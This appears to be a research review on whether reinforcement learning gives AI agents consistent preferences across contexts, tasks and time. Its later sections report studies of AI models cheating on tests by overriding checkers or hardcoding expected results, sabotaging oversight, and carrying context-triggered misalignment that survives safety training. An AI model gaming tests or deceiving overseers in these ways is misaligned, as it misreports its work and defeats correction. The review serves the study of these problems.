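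Their other evidence comes from animals. They write that the brain may compare food, drink and company in something like a common currency, but that their relative values change with context. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one.

Supporters of scalar reward think the objectives can always be combined. In *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley report that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". One scalar reward that selects the robot's compromise is the lower of the two scores, given at the end of the episode. Vamplew and colleagues accept that such rewards exist but point out that they make learning slow, because the agent gets no feedback until the end, and that the agent has to keep track of its score on each objective. Such a reward also determines how the agent treats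 chance. A coin toss between the two extreme policies averages 5 on each objective, but the lower score is 0 on every run. An agent trained on the combined reward would therefore avoid the toss, even if the designer cared only about long-run averages.

Bowling and colleagues reply that goals that can't be reduced to a single number violate at least one of their axioms. Their example is a goal with a constraint, which can be adapted to a taxi. A fast trip scores 1 for speed and −1 for safety, and a slow trip scores 0 and +1. The goal is to be as fast as possible while keeping average safety at 0 or above. A coin toss between fast and slow meets the constraint and a certain fast trip doesn't, so the toss is better under this goal. If each option is then mixed half and half with a slow trip, the toss becomes a 25% chance of a fast trip, and the certain fast trip becomes a 50% chance. Both mixtures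 meet the constraint, but the second is faster on average, so it is now better. This reversal violates the independence axiom.

This reply shows a drawback of such goals, but it doesn't show that nobody should have them. Many people would accept a safety limit of this kind knowing that it violates independence. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that a vector of Markov rewards can pick out any set of policies that don't randomise. That includes the policies that satisfy Alice's wish for the same food in both rooms. Suppose one reward is +1 for apple in the kitchen and −1 for apple in the canteen, and a second reward is its opposite. If both totals must be at least zero, only the two policies that choose the same food in both rooms pass. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues proposed treating scalar and multi-objective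 methods as parts of one framework based on utility.

A weighted sum with fixed weights has stable trade-offs, so a policy trained on a scalar reward could still be consistent even if Vamplew and colleagues are right about goals. A vector of rewards wouldn't guarantee consistency, because one of its advantages, in their view, is that the agent can change its trade-offs quickly when people's priorities change.

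### What each view can take from the mathematics

If the reward depends only on outcomes and training covers a wide range of choices, the same ranking of outcomes earns the most reward in every context, and a policy that departs from it anywhere in training loses reward. This supports the view that training pushes toward general preferences. The fact that reward is a single number doesn't, because training on separate episodes never compares a reward in one context with a reward in another, even though both are on the same scale. To extend the ranking to the garden, defenders of the view need a further claim about how networks generalise.

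The split into separate problems helps the contextual view more, because it shows that an optimal policy need not weigh one context against another. But it doesn't favour contextual preferences over consistent ones. If rewards depend only on outcomes, a policy with one ranking everywhere is just as optimal as one whose ranking changes in places it never visited. Defenders of the contextual view therefore also need a claim about generalisation to explain why training would produce the second policy.

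Pretraining and training history could decide the result in ties like this one. There is no tie when training covers contexts that reward different rankings, as in the circular example.

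## Whether long tasks force one consistent aim over time

Training on a single reward splits into separate problems only if each episode stays in one context, and longer tasks often pass through several. An agent repairing a program may read a bug report, search the code, edit a file and run the tests before it receives a single score. That score depends on all of these steps, so time the agent spends in one context can reduce what it achieves in another.

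### One hour for two rooms

Suppose an agent has an hour to divide between the kitchen and the canteen in ten-minute blocks. It fetches the easiest food in each room first, so it earns fewer points with each additional block it spends there.

| | 1st block | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Canteen | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The best plan spends four blocks in the kitchen and two in the canteen, collecting the six largest rewards for a total of 40 points. Doubling every reward in the canteen wouldn't change the best policy if each room had a separate episode, but in the shared hour it changes the best plan to three blocks in each room. The reward in the shared hour determines how much time in one room is worth compared with time in the other, and a policy that isn't based on that comparison earns less.

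The pressure can be weak, though. With the original rewards, an agent that habitually leaves the kitchen after forty minutes doesn't need to compare the rooms. If the episodes also vary in length, this habit earns 24 of a possible 25 points in half an hour and 44 of a possible 45 in eighty minutes. The habit loses only one point per episode, so training has little to correct, and the agent would recover that point with a slightly longer list of habits, one for each episode length.

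Long episodes also don't remove circular preferences by themselves. With the earlier circular reward for the kitchen, canteen and garden, the circular policy still earns every available point if one episode includes all three places and allows one choice in each. It would lose points only if its choices competed for something, such as time, money or space on a tray.

### How credit reaches an early action

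Even when the return favours a consistent plan, the training algorithm has to identify which early actions helped, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose the agent can pick up a tray in the kitchen. The tray earns nothing then, but it later lets the agent carry one more item from the canteen, which is worth a point. In between, twenty chance events each add or subtract a point.

On average, the basic policy-gradient update gives the tray the right credit, but the twenty chance events give the return a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, which makes the tray's one-point effect hard to detect. An observer would need about 320 episodes, half with the tray and half without, for the effect to be twice the standard error. With 200 chance events, that rises to about 3,200. If later rewards count in full, delay does harm only by allowing more chance events to affect the return. If the developers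 discount rewards with γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about 0.5 per cent of its value, so the tray would receive almost no credit.

Another method trains a second network, often called a critic, to estimate the return still to come from each state. The algorithm then judges an action by how much better things look afterwards:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the immediate reward, V(s) is the critic's estimate before the action and V(s′) is its estimate after it. If the critic estimates 5 points without the tray and 6 with it, then at γ = 1 picking up the tray gives δ = 0 + 6 − 5 = 1. The action is credited immediately, and most of the noise is gone because the critic's estimates already average over many episodes. But the critic has to learn those estimates first. In the simplest version, it updates each state's estimate from the next state's, so a reward twenty steps away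 may need about twenty episodes to affect the estimate at the tray. Until then, errors in the critic's estimates carry over into the policy.

Language-model training with GRPO has no critic, so every token (a word or word fragment) receives the attempt's single score. In a successful answer of 1,000 tokens, a wrong turn at token 200 is reinforced as much as the insight at token 800 that corrected it. Over many attempts, the wrong turn should appear more often in failures, so its reinforcement fades. But longer attempts have more choices sharing one score. The first token receives as much of the score as the last, so delay doesn't weaken it, but delay does make success rarer on hard tasks. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so, with a pass-or-fail reward, produce no update.

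All these methods have difficulty with actions like picking up the tray. *Cohering Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup, 2026) discusses actions, such as organising a workspace or leaving a note, that earn no reward directly but change what the agent can do later. Standard theory makes the Markov assumption, that the current state includes everything relevant to the future. If the state leaves out the note or the tray, a critic gives the same estimate with and without it, and the later benefit looks like luck. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that an agent may eventually learn to prepare through random exploration and averaging, but they don't expect it to do so robustly.

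They conclude that reward maximisation needs a second principle, which they call coherence. By this they mean a good fit between an agent and its surroundings, not consistent preferences. Their case for it is philosophical, with a mathematical sketch and no experiment. Their point about credit matters here whether or not one accepts that conclusion, because preparation connects one context to another. An agent that never learns to pick up the tray acts in the kitchen as though the canteen didn't exist, even though both count towards its return. The difficulty shrinks if the agent can see its full history, since, as Harutyunyan and colleagues note, the complete record of observations satisfies the Markov assumption. A language model that receives its whole transcript as input comes close to this.

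### Discounting and changes of plan

Long tasks raise a question that short ones don't, which is whether an agent keeps to its own plan. Suppose it can have 10 points at step 5 or 12 points at step 6. The standard return discounts exponentially. At γ = 0.9 and seen from step 0, the two options are worth:

10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90 and 12 × 0.9⁶ = 6.38

Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 can take 10 points at step 5 or wait for 12 points at step 6. It plans in advance to wait, and it still waits when step 5 arrives, because the rewards are then worth 10 and 10.8. The number of steps until the rewards cancels out of the comparison, so the agent prefers to wait whenever γ is greater than 10/12, or about 0.83. With γ = 0.8, it would choose the 10 points both in advance and at step 5. Exponential discounting therefore keeps the agent's choice the same over time, whether or not that choice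 is to wait.

Psychologists use hyperbolic discounting to describe impulsive choices in people and animals. In its simplest version, it divides a reward by one plus its delay. Under this rule, the options are worth 10/6 = 1.67 and 12/7 = 1.71 at step 0, so the agent again plans to wait. At step 5 they are worth 10/1 = 10 and 12/2 = 6, so it takes the 10. Its preference switches once the smaller reward is less than four steps away. If the agent had bought a bowl at step 0 to hold the larger reward, it would have wasted the money. Judged by its preferences at step 0, that is worse than planning to take the 10 from the start and not buying the bowl.

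Reinforcement learning normally discounts exponentially or not at all, so the return in one episode never rewards this kind of reversal. A policy can still acquire it in other ways. A language model could learn it from training data, which includes a great deal of text by people who plan to save and then spend. Developers can also use different discounts for different tasks. Suppose an agent learned to discount at 0.9 in the kitchen and 0.8 in the canteen. Either discount alone would produce stable plans, but with both, the agent would plan in the kitchen to wait for the 12 points in the canteen, then take the 10 once it got there.

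### After the last step

The return counts only rewards received before the episode ends. If the agent leaves the kitchen filthy at the end of its hour and the next episode starts with a clean kitchen, the mess doesn't lower its return. One agent might stop caring about food when the hour ends, another might keep fetching it for days if allowed, and a third might have been waiting for the hour to end so that it could do something else. All three earn the same reward as long as each acts optimally during the hour.

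Developers can hide from the agent when an episode will end. If each step has a 10% chance of being the last, the agent survives t steps with probability 0.9ᵗ, which has the same effect on the best policy as discounting at 0.9. The agent then never reaches a step where later rewards clearly stop mattering. But only about 1 in 38,000 training episodes would last 100 steps (0.9¹⁰⁰), so training would still barely constrain what the agent does after that.

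Longer training episodes expose a policy to conflicts across longer periods, but only within an episode. A policy trained on hour-long episodes has faced conflicts between the first minute and the fiftieth, but not between Monday and Friday. Whether it would treat Friday as it treats the fiftieth minute depends on how it generalises.

### What the Hot Mess study measured

How models behave on long tasks is a separate question from what training rewards. The best-known attempt to answer it began with a blog post by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who questioned the assumption that a superintelligent AI would also be "supercoherent". He wrote that humans are the cleverest animals and yet are a "hot mess" of self-undermining behaviour and changing objectives.

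Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, with Sohl-Dickstein as a co-author, turned the idea into a measurement. They asked each model the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 as more of the error comes from scatter rather than bias.

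For coding tasks, the researchers recorded which automatic tests the model's program passed in each of 30 runs. A single test would give these figures:

| Passes in 30 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

With one pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. A model that nearly always succeeds therefore scores high on incoherence, because its few failures differ from its usual behavior. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a related formula based on the answer probabilities and got similar results with two alternatives.

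The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025 and are well behind today's. The tasks were:

- GPQA and MMLU, multiple-choice tests of scientific reasoning and general knowledge, with ten different sets of worked examples and three samples for each set
- SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems, with up to 250 messages and an hour for each attempt
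- questions about safety, such as whether the model would accept being switched off, both with answer options and without
- an artificial task in which small networks learned to copy an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function.

The researchers took at least 30 samples per question unless they stated otherwise. Safety questions without answer options had no correct answer to compare with, so for these they converted each answer into a list of numbers and measured only how much the wording varied.

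The clearest finding by Hägele and colleagues was that error-incoherence was higher in every setting on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample when asked about being disconnected. Because models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median had markedly higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate.

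The effect of model size depended on the task and its difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, but the results were noisy. In the optimiser task, with networks from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, increasing size reduced bias much faster than variance. The larger networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also includes the survey from Sohl-Dickstein's blog post, in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, but these rankings reflect people's impressions.

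Averaging several attempts lowered error-incoherence. The researchers took 320 samples per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged the answers in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if a model starts with a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging three attempts cuts the variance to 0.1 and the error-incoherence to 50%. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file usually can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo the first one. The researchers suggest that this is why errors build up over long tasks, but they didn't test the mechanism.

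The study compares repeated attempts at one question, so it doesn't measure whether preferences are consistent across contexts. That would require comparing different questions that offer the same outcomes. Suppose an agent always fetches the apple when offered apple or cake in the kitchen, and always fetches the cake in the garden. Its preferences reverse between contexts, but repeating either choice 30 times would show no variation. Another agent might want the apple everywhere but drop it half the time on the way back. Its results would have high variance even though its preferences are consistent.

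### Criticism and replies

The paper soon drew criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected mainly to the paper's claims about model size. He wrote that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or improved as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

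RobertM also objected to the word "incoherence". By this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent even though it hardly ever failed, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He added that a small network that misses its target because it lacks ability doesn't have a different goal, so the optimiser task can't show whether models acquire the right goals before they become good at pursuing them. He accepted that the paper could have honestly reported a link between incoherence and task length.

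The abstract in the conference listing for *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence" where a later version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". One of the paper's authors replied that "incoherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been more precise. The same author agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for alignment.

Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He said the results on size are mixed and show only that greater intelligence doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, while the link with length is extremely robust. He argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error but put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. He also thought RobertM's nearly perfect model would be reassuring, because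 any goal it pursued against its training would probably differ between copies and over time. That last claim goes further than the data, because a model's wrong answers about chemistry can change from run to run without its goals changing.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding about length itself. A short chain of plausible reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one could justify any of them. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of the question, whatever the model. This is more plausible because, in the hot mess paper, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers deliberately gave models a larger reasoning budget. If length alone scattered the answers, it should have risen. Unusually long attempts may simply be the ones in which the model got confused.

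The finding isn't an automatic result of difficulty, even if its cause is uncertain. Under the coding formula, a lower pass rate on a single test means lower error-incoherence, because a model that always fails is consistent. This answers a commenter who thought the finding was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes and mistakes are random.

### The growth in task length

Another commenter asked how agents could be getting less coherent while companies competed to make them work for longer. The usual measure of this progress is the 50% time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

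The time horizon had been doubling about every four months before METR's latest update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the horizon at a stricter 80% success rate rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026.

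METR's tasks are nearly too short to measure the newest models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but only 5 of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, Newsroom America reports, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

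The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The same proportional increase in horizon can also reflect different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

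Everyday work is harder than the benchmark. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, based on figures the companies published about their own staff's use of AI. The OpenAI estimate includes his adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

These measurements don't contradict the Hot Mess study, because a model can fail less often while its remaining failures become more erratic. A longer horizon also doesn't require steadier preferences. If a model must get all n steps of a task right, and each succeeds with probability q, it completes the task with probability qⁿ. To complete half of its 100-step tasks, q must be about 99.3%. For 200-step tasks, q must be about 99.65%. Halving the error rate per step therefore doubles the horizon without any change in what the model is trying to do.

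Completing a long task shows that an agent can keep one aim throughout, even as the setting changes many times. But the instructions supply that aim, and as *Two Tales* pointed out, an agent can pursue a goal in every task without having one goal that lasts across tasks.

A long horizon may not show which aim the agent kept to. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert gives the model's horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are left out and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. An agent that aimed only to pass the tests, like the fitness-seeker described earlier, would look most capable if cheating counted as success.

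### Telling competence from steadier aims

An experiment could separate the two by training a pair of agents from the same language model, with the same rewards and total number of steps. One agent would always visit the kitchen and the canteen in separate episodes, while the other would visit both within the same hour.

To measure competence, the researchers would tell each agent exactly what to fetch and record how often it succeeded on tasks of different lengths. They would then compare the agents at stages of training where their success rates matched, to avoid mistaking a difference in skill for a difference in preference.

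To measure the agents' aims, researchers would let them choose. They could ask each agent to plan its hour and see how many minutes in the canteen it would give up for one more apple. They would offer it the same trade in the kitchen, the canteen and the garden, early and late in the hour, and in tasks that ran well past the hour. They could also offer 10 points soon or 12 points a step later, and vary how far away both rewards are, to look for the preference reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts.

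Each choice would need perhaps 30 repetitions to distinguish random variation from a change between contexts. If an agent took the apple 60% of the time in both the kitchen and the garden, its choices would vary, but its preference would be the same in both places. An agent that took it every time in the kitchen and 20% of the time in the garden would have the same average, but its preference would depend on where it was.

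If long episodes improve only competence, the shared-hour agent's trade-offs should vary between settings as much as the other agent's do when both are equally skilled. If its trade-offs are steadier in the kitchen and the canteen but not in the garden, the shared hour has made them consistent only in the two rooms between which the agent had to divide its time. If they are also steadier in the garden and after the hour has ended, that would be evidence that long tasks give the agent an aim that persists outside its training.

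## Whether many tasks under one reward produce one set of preferences

In a long episode, several contexts can compete for the agent's time. Developers of language models also combine contexts by training one model on mathematics, programming, conversation and other tasks in separate episodes. These tasks never compete within an episode, but training on each one updates the same network, which might be enough to give the policy one set of preferences.

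### How tasks combine in one objective

A reward mixture combines tasks with separate rewards into one objective. As with the kitchen and the canteen, the objective is a weighted average, and each task's weight is its share of training. Developers can set the shares by choosing how often to sample each task. If they just merge their datasets, the shares depend on the sizes of the datasets. Merging 30,000 mathematics problems with 10,000 programming problems gives shares of 75% and 25%, so mathematics counts three times as much even if nobody intended that.

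Each update adds up the tasks' gradients, weighted by each task's share of the training samples, so a task with larger gradients has more influence than its share alone would give it. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured this in language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They sampled programming, mathematics, financial questions and a number puzzle equally often. The squared size of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the mathematics gradient, so the gradient itself was up to almost four times as large. In a mixture of three mathematics tasks, the squared size of the basic arithmetic gradient was up to 33 times that of the others. They trained with GRPO, which normalises away differences in reward scale, so those differences don't explain the gap.

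Larger gradients didn't consistently reflect greater improvement, which might have justified them. Programming showed some of the smallest improvements despite its large gradients, and arithmetic stopped improving much early on while its gradients stayed the largest. When Wu and colleagues sampled the large-gradient tasks more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons. Prompt length didn't explain the differences in gradient size either. If two tasks compete for the same part of a network, the one that shapes it more may therefore not be the one the designers weighted more heavily.

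Gradients from different tasks can also point in opposite directions. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) names this as one of the two central difficulties of training on many tasks, along with sensitivity to the tasks' weights. In this example, the earlier policy, which adds a shared number s to a separate number d for each context, chooses outcome X over outcome Y with probability σ(s + d). Every number starts at 0. The table gives the average change in s + d after one update with a step size of 1. A positive change makes X more likely.

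| What earns 1 point | Task one | Task two | A task outside training |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in both tasks, shares 70/30 | +0.425 | +0.325 | +0.25 |
| X in task one, Y in task two, shares 50/50 | +0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| X in task one, Y in task two, shares 70/30 | +0.275 | +0.025 | +0.10 |

When both tasks reward X, they push the shared number in the same direction, and the policy also prefers X on a task it wasn't trained on. When the tasks conflict in equal shares, their effects on the shared number cancel, so the policy learns a separate habit for each task and no preference that carries over to a new one.

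With shares of 70/30, the first update makes X slightly more likely even in task two, where X earns nothing, because task one's effect on the shared number outweighs task two's correction. Later, the policy becomes nearly certain of its choice in task one, so that task's gradient shrinks and updates begin to make X less likely in task two.

### When it pays to tell tasks apart

In the 70/30 case, a policy that recognises the tasks can choose X in task one and Y in task two, and so earn 1 point every time. A policy that can't tell them apart, and chooses X with probability x, earns on average

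0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x

A policy that can't recognise the task does best by always choosing X, which gives an average reward of 0.7. Recognising the task raises the average reward by 0.3 points per episode, so if the policy can learn to do this, training favours choosing by context over a fixed preference for X.

The policy may not always recognize which task it faces. Suppose it has a cue that identifies the current task correctly with probability q, whichever task it is. In the 70/30 mixture, following the cue earns q on average and ignoring it earns 0.7, so following it is better only if q is above 0.7. With equal shares, the threshold is 0.5. A cue that is right 60% of the time is therefore worth following in balanced training but not in the 70/30 mixture. The earlier result that a context's share doesn't affect the best policy holds only if the policy can tell the contexts apart.

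Language models can usually distinguish tasks by their prompts. A request for a Python program looks very different from a request for advice about a landlord, so when the tasks reward different things, training can easily find a policy that changes its behavior depending on the task.

Like the assistant that does whatever its user asks, the switching policy might have a single aim, which is to score points. A third task in which only Z earns points could test this. A policy that aimed at points would try to find out what earned them, while one that had learned two separate habits would have no particular reason to look for Z.

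### Why the balance of tasks matters

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Connect the Dots*, prove a result about a very similar case. Their policy sees one of two contexts, described by the pairs of numbers z = (0.6, 0.4) and z = (0.4, 0.6), and takes one of two actions. Action 1 earns the first number and action 2 earns the second, so action 1 is better in the first context and action 2 is better in the second. The policy takes action 1 with probability

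σ(w₁z₁ − w₂z₂ + b₁ − b₂)

The weights w₁ and w₂ multiply the description of the context, so the policy can respond to the context. The biases b₁ and b₂ make one action more likely by the same amount in both contexts. All four numbers start at 0, and training uses the basic policy-gradient rule.

If the contexts come up equally often, the biases stay at 0 on average, the two weights grow together, and the policy's probability of taking the better action approaches 1 in both contexts. But if the first context has a share ρ greater than a half, b₁ initially rises at a rate of 0.05(2ρ − 1) and b₂ falls at the same rate. At ρ = 0.7, these rates are 0.02 and −0.02. When the effect of the weights is included, the quantity inside σ rises at a rate of 0.051 in the first context and 0.049 in the second. So training first makes action 1 more likely in both contexts, almost equally, even though it is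 the worse action in the second.

If the weights can grow without limit, the policy eventually learns the right action in each context, but this can take a very long time. In a simulation where the first context had an 80% share, the policy still preferred action 1 in the second context after 800,000 updates.

With weight decay, a common penalty that keeps the numbers in a network small, the policy may never recover. Chen and colleagues calculated the policy that training would end with for eleven shares between 0 and 1. At 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the policies responded to context. At 0.7 and above, they strongly favoured action 1 in both contexts, and at 0.3 and below, action 2.

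Suppose action 1 earns an average reward of 0.6 in 70% of training contexts and 0.4 in the other 30%, where action 2 earns 0.6. A policy that always takes action 1 then averages 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 in training, but only 0.46 if the shares are reversed in use. A policy that always picks the better action averages 0.6 in both cases. Unbalanced training can thus produce a policy that prefers the same action in every context, regardless of what that action achieves.

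The result depends on how alike the contexts look. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the penalty for shifting the policy by one unit towards the right action in each context is 125 times as large as the penalty for shifting it by one unit towards action 1 in both. If the policy instead saw the contexts as (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ratio would be 5. A language model that receives obvious requests for programming and for advice is probably closer to the second case. The proof also covers only a policy with four adjustable numbers, so it shows how imbalance can cause a fixed preference but doesn't establish how often this happens in large networks.

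The main experiments in *Connect the Dots* train language models in settings where a fixed preference is useless. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, crosses a grid by choosing actions labelled A to D, and each new environment shuffles which letter means which direction. The model attempts several tasks in the same environment and writes itself notes between them. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate from about 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. The researchers found that this ability to learn about an environment could carry over to other kinds of environment. Training on a mixture of contexts can thus teach one general procedure, although learning how an environment works could serve any aim.

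### Misconduct that spread beyond its training tasks

Experiments on bad behaviour in language models offer a rougher test of whether one disposition governs many tasks. Researchers train a model to misbehave in one kind of task and then count how often it misbehaves in others. This evidence bears only indirectly on consistent preferences, because the researchers count bad answers rather than test choices among a fixed list of outcomes. But if training on one task changes a model's answers to unrelated questions, the model has learned more than a habit specific to that task.

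The best-known result is that training on insecure code can make a model hostile in unrelated conversations. It comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure Python programs, and it went on to praise Nazis, give dangerous medical advice and lie about facts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the ordinary test questions and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled programming tasks, which were closer to its training data.

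The model might have copied a bad character from the example answers, which contain far more information than a reward does. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect. They trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers in one of four areas: programming, health, law or car maintenance. They then asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

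These answers became more common as training continued. Many models also became incoherent late in training, so Wang and colleagues measured them at an earlier stage. A reward consisting of a single number for each wrong answer was enough to produce a broad change. The researchers take this as a sign that the model already had a representation of general misconduct, which the reward strengthened.

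When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of o3-mini trained without safety data, the misconduct was more widespread. Leaving out safety training did not have this effect in their supervised experiments on GPT-4o. They suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it produces the answers that receive the reward.

Training on misconduct that looks less malicious has narrower effects. When Wang and colleagues' models learned to cheat on real programming tasks, they became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more often, but they didn't become broadly misaligned.

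*Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports cheating that spread within programming. Its training task is a number puzzle that a model can pass by overriding the program that checks its answer. Models learned to cheat from examples and then through reinforcement learning. The researchers tested them on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. One model's rate of cheating rose from 4% before this training to 41% after it. Another cheated 3% of the time after the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning.

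The models cheated on HumanEval by writing the expected test results into their programs, a different method from the one they had learned on the puzzle. This is good evidence that they had acquired a general tendency to exploit tests. It is weaker evidence of a preference that extends to all work, because both settings involve programs and automatic checks.

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment that used training closer to commercial practice. Models learned reward hacking through reinforcement learning in a production setting, writing out their reasoning throughout. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the tests that followed included ordinary chat questions, scenarios in which the model acted as an agent, and realistic sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The models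 became misaligned in ways that went beyond reward hacking. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a July 2026 incident that was not part of such an experiment. It concludes that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a test was scored rather than to steal its answers.

### Misconduct that stayed tied to a context

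MacDiarmid and colleagues then tried to correct the misalignment in their models with safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared from the chat tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained on some agentic tests. Even the worst of these results was an improvement, so the training partly carried over to agentic work. Still, one round of training had left the same model with different standards in different kinds of work.

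Dubiński and colleagues produced similar splits with supervised fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 80% of them ordinary and 20% of them fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. On the standard questions, the model gave no misaligned answers. When a question mentioned the sea, it sometimes did:

- "Hey I feel bored on a fishing trip" produced misaligned answers 8.7% of the time.
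- A question about making quick money in the maritime industry produced them 4.3% of the time.
- A question about choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner produced them 1.4% of the time.

None of these questions asked for a recipe, so the misconduct was broad in subject but depended on a cue.

The effect was larger when the insecure programs were mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure programs, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard testing. When it was told to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure programs. The share of insecure programs made surprisingly little difference to misalignment under the formatting instruction, given that the helpful conversations almost eliminated it without that instruction.

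Their explanation resembles the policy with one shared number and a separate number for each task. Fine-tuning can change the model's tendencies in general, and also its tendencies when particular features, such as a code template, are present. Ordinary examples counteract the general change, because it makes the model worse at ordinary conversation. They do little to counteract a change that only has an effect when a code template is present.

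Later training on good examples can also leave such a tendency behind. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 and still found misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when they asked for a Python string, about ten times the rate without that instruction. Their result shows that a clean score on standard questions can miss some misalignment, though little remained and it appeared on only two of the eight questions.

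Dubiński and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in their own experiments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, may cause weaker splits. The researchers imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers to trivia questions. Its misalignment rate under the training instruction was 11.6%, compared with 21.6% when the wrong answers came from another model. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers that included written reasoning, down from 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

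Reinforcement learning can nevertheless produce a clear split, as Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on a mixture that closely matches the case of X and Y. Each request appeared twice, once in plain words and once rewritten as a mathematics problem. They rewarded helpful answers to all requests except harmful ones in plain words, and penalized the model for complying with those. After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new harmful requests in mathematical form, up from 8%.

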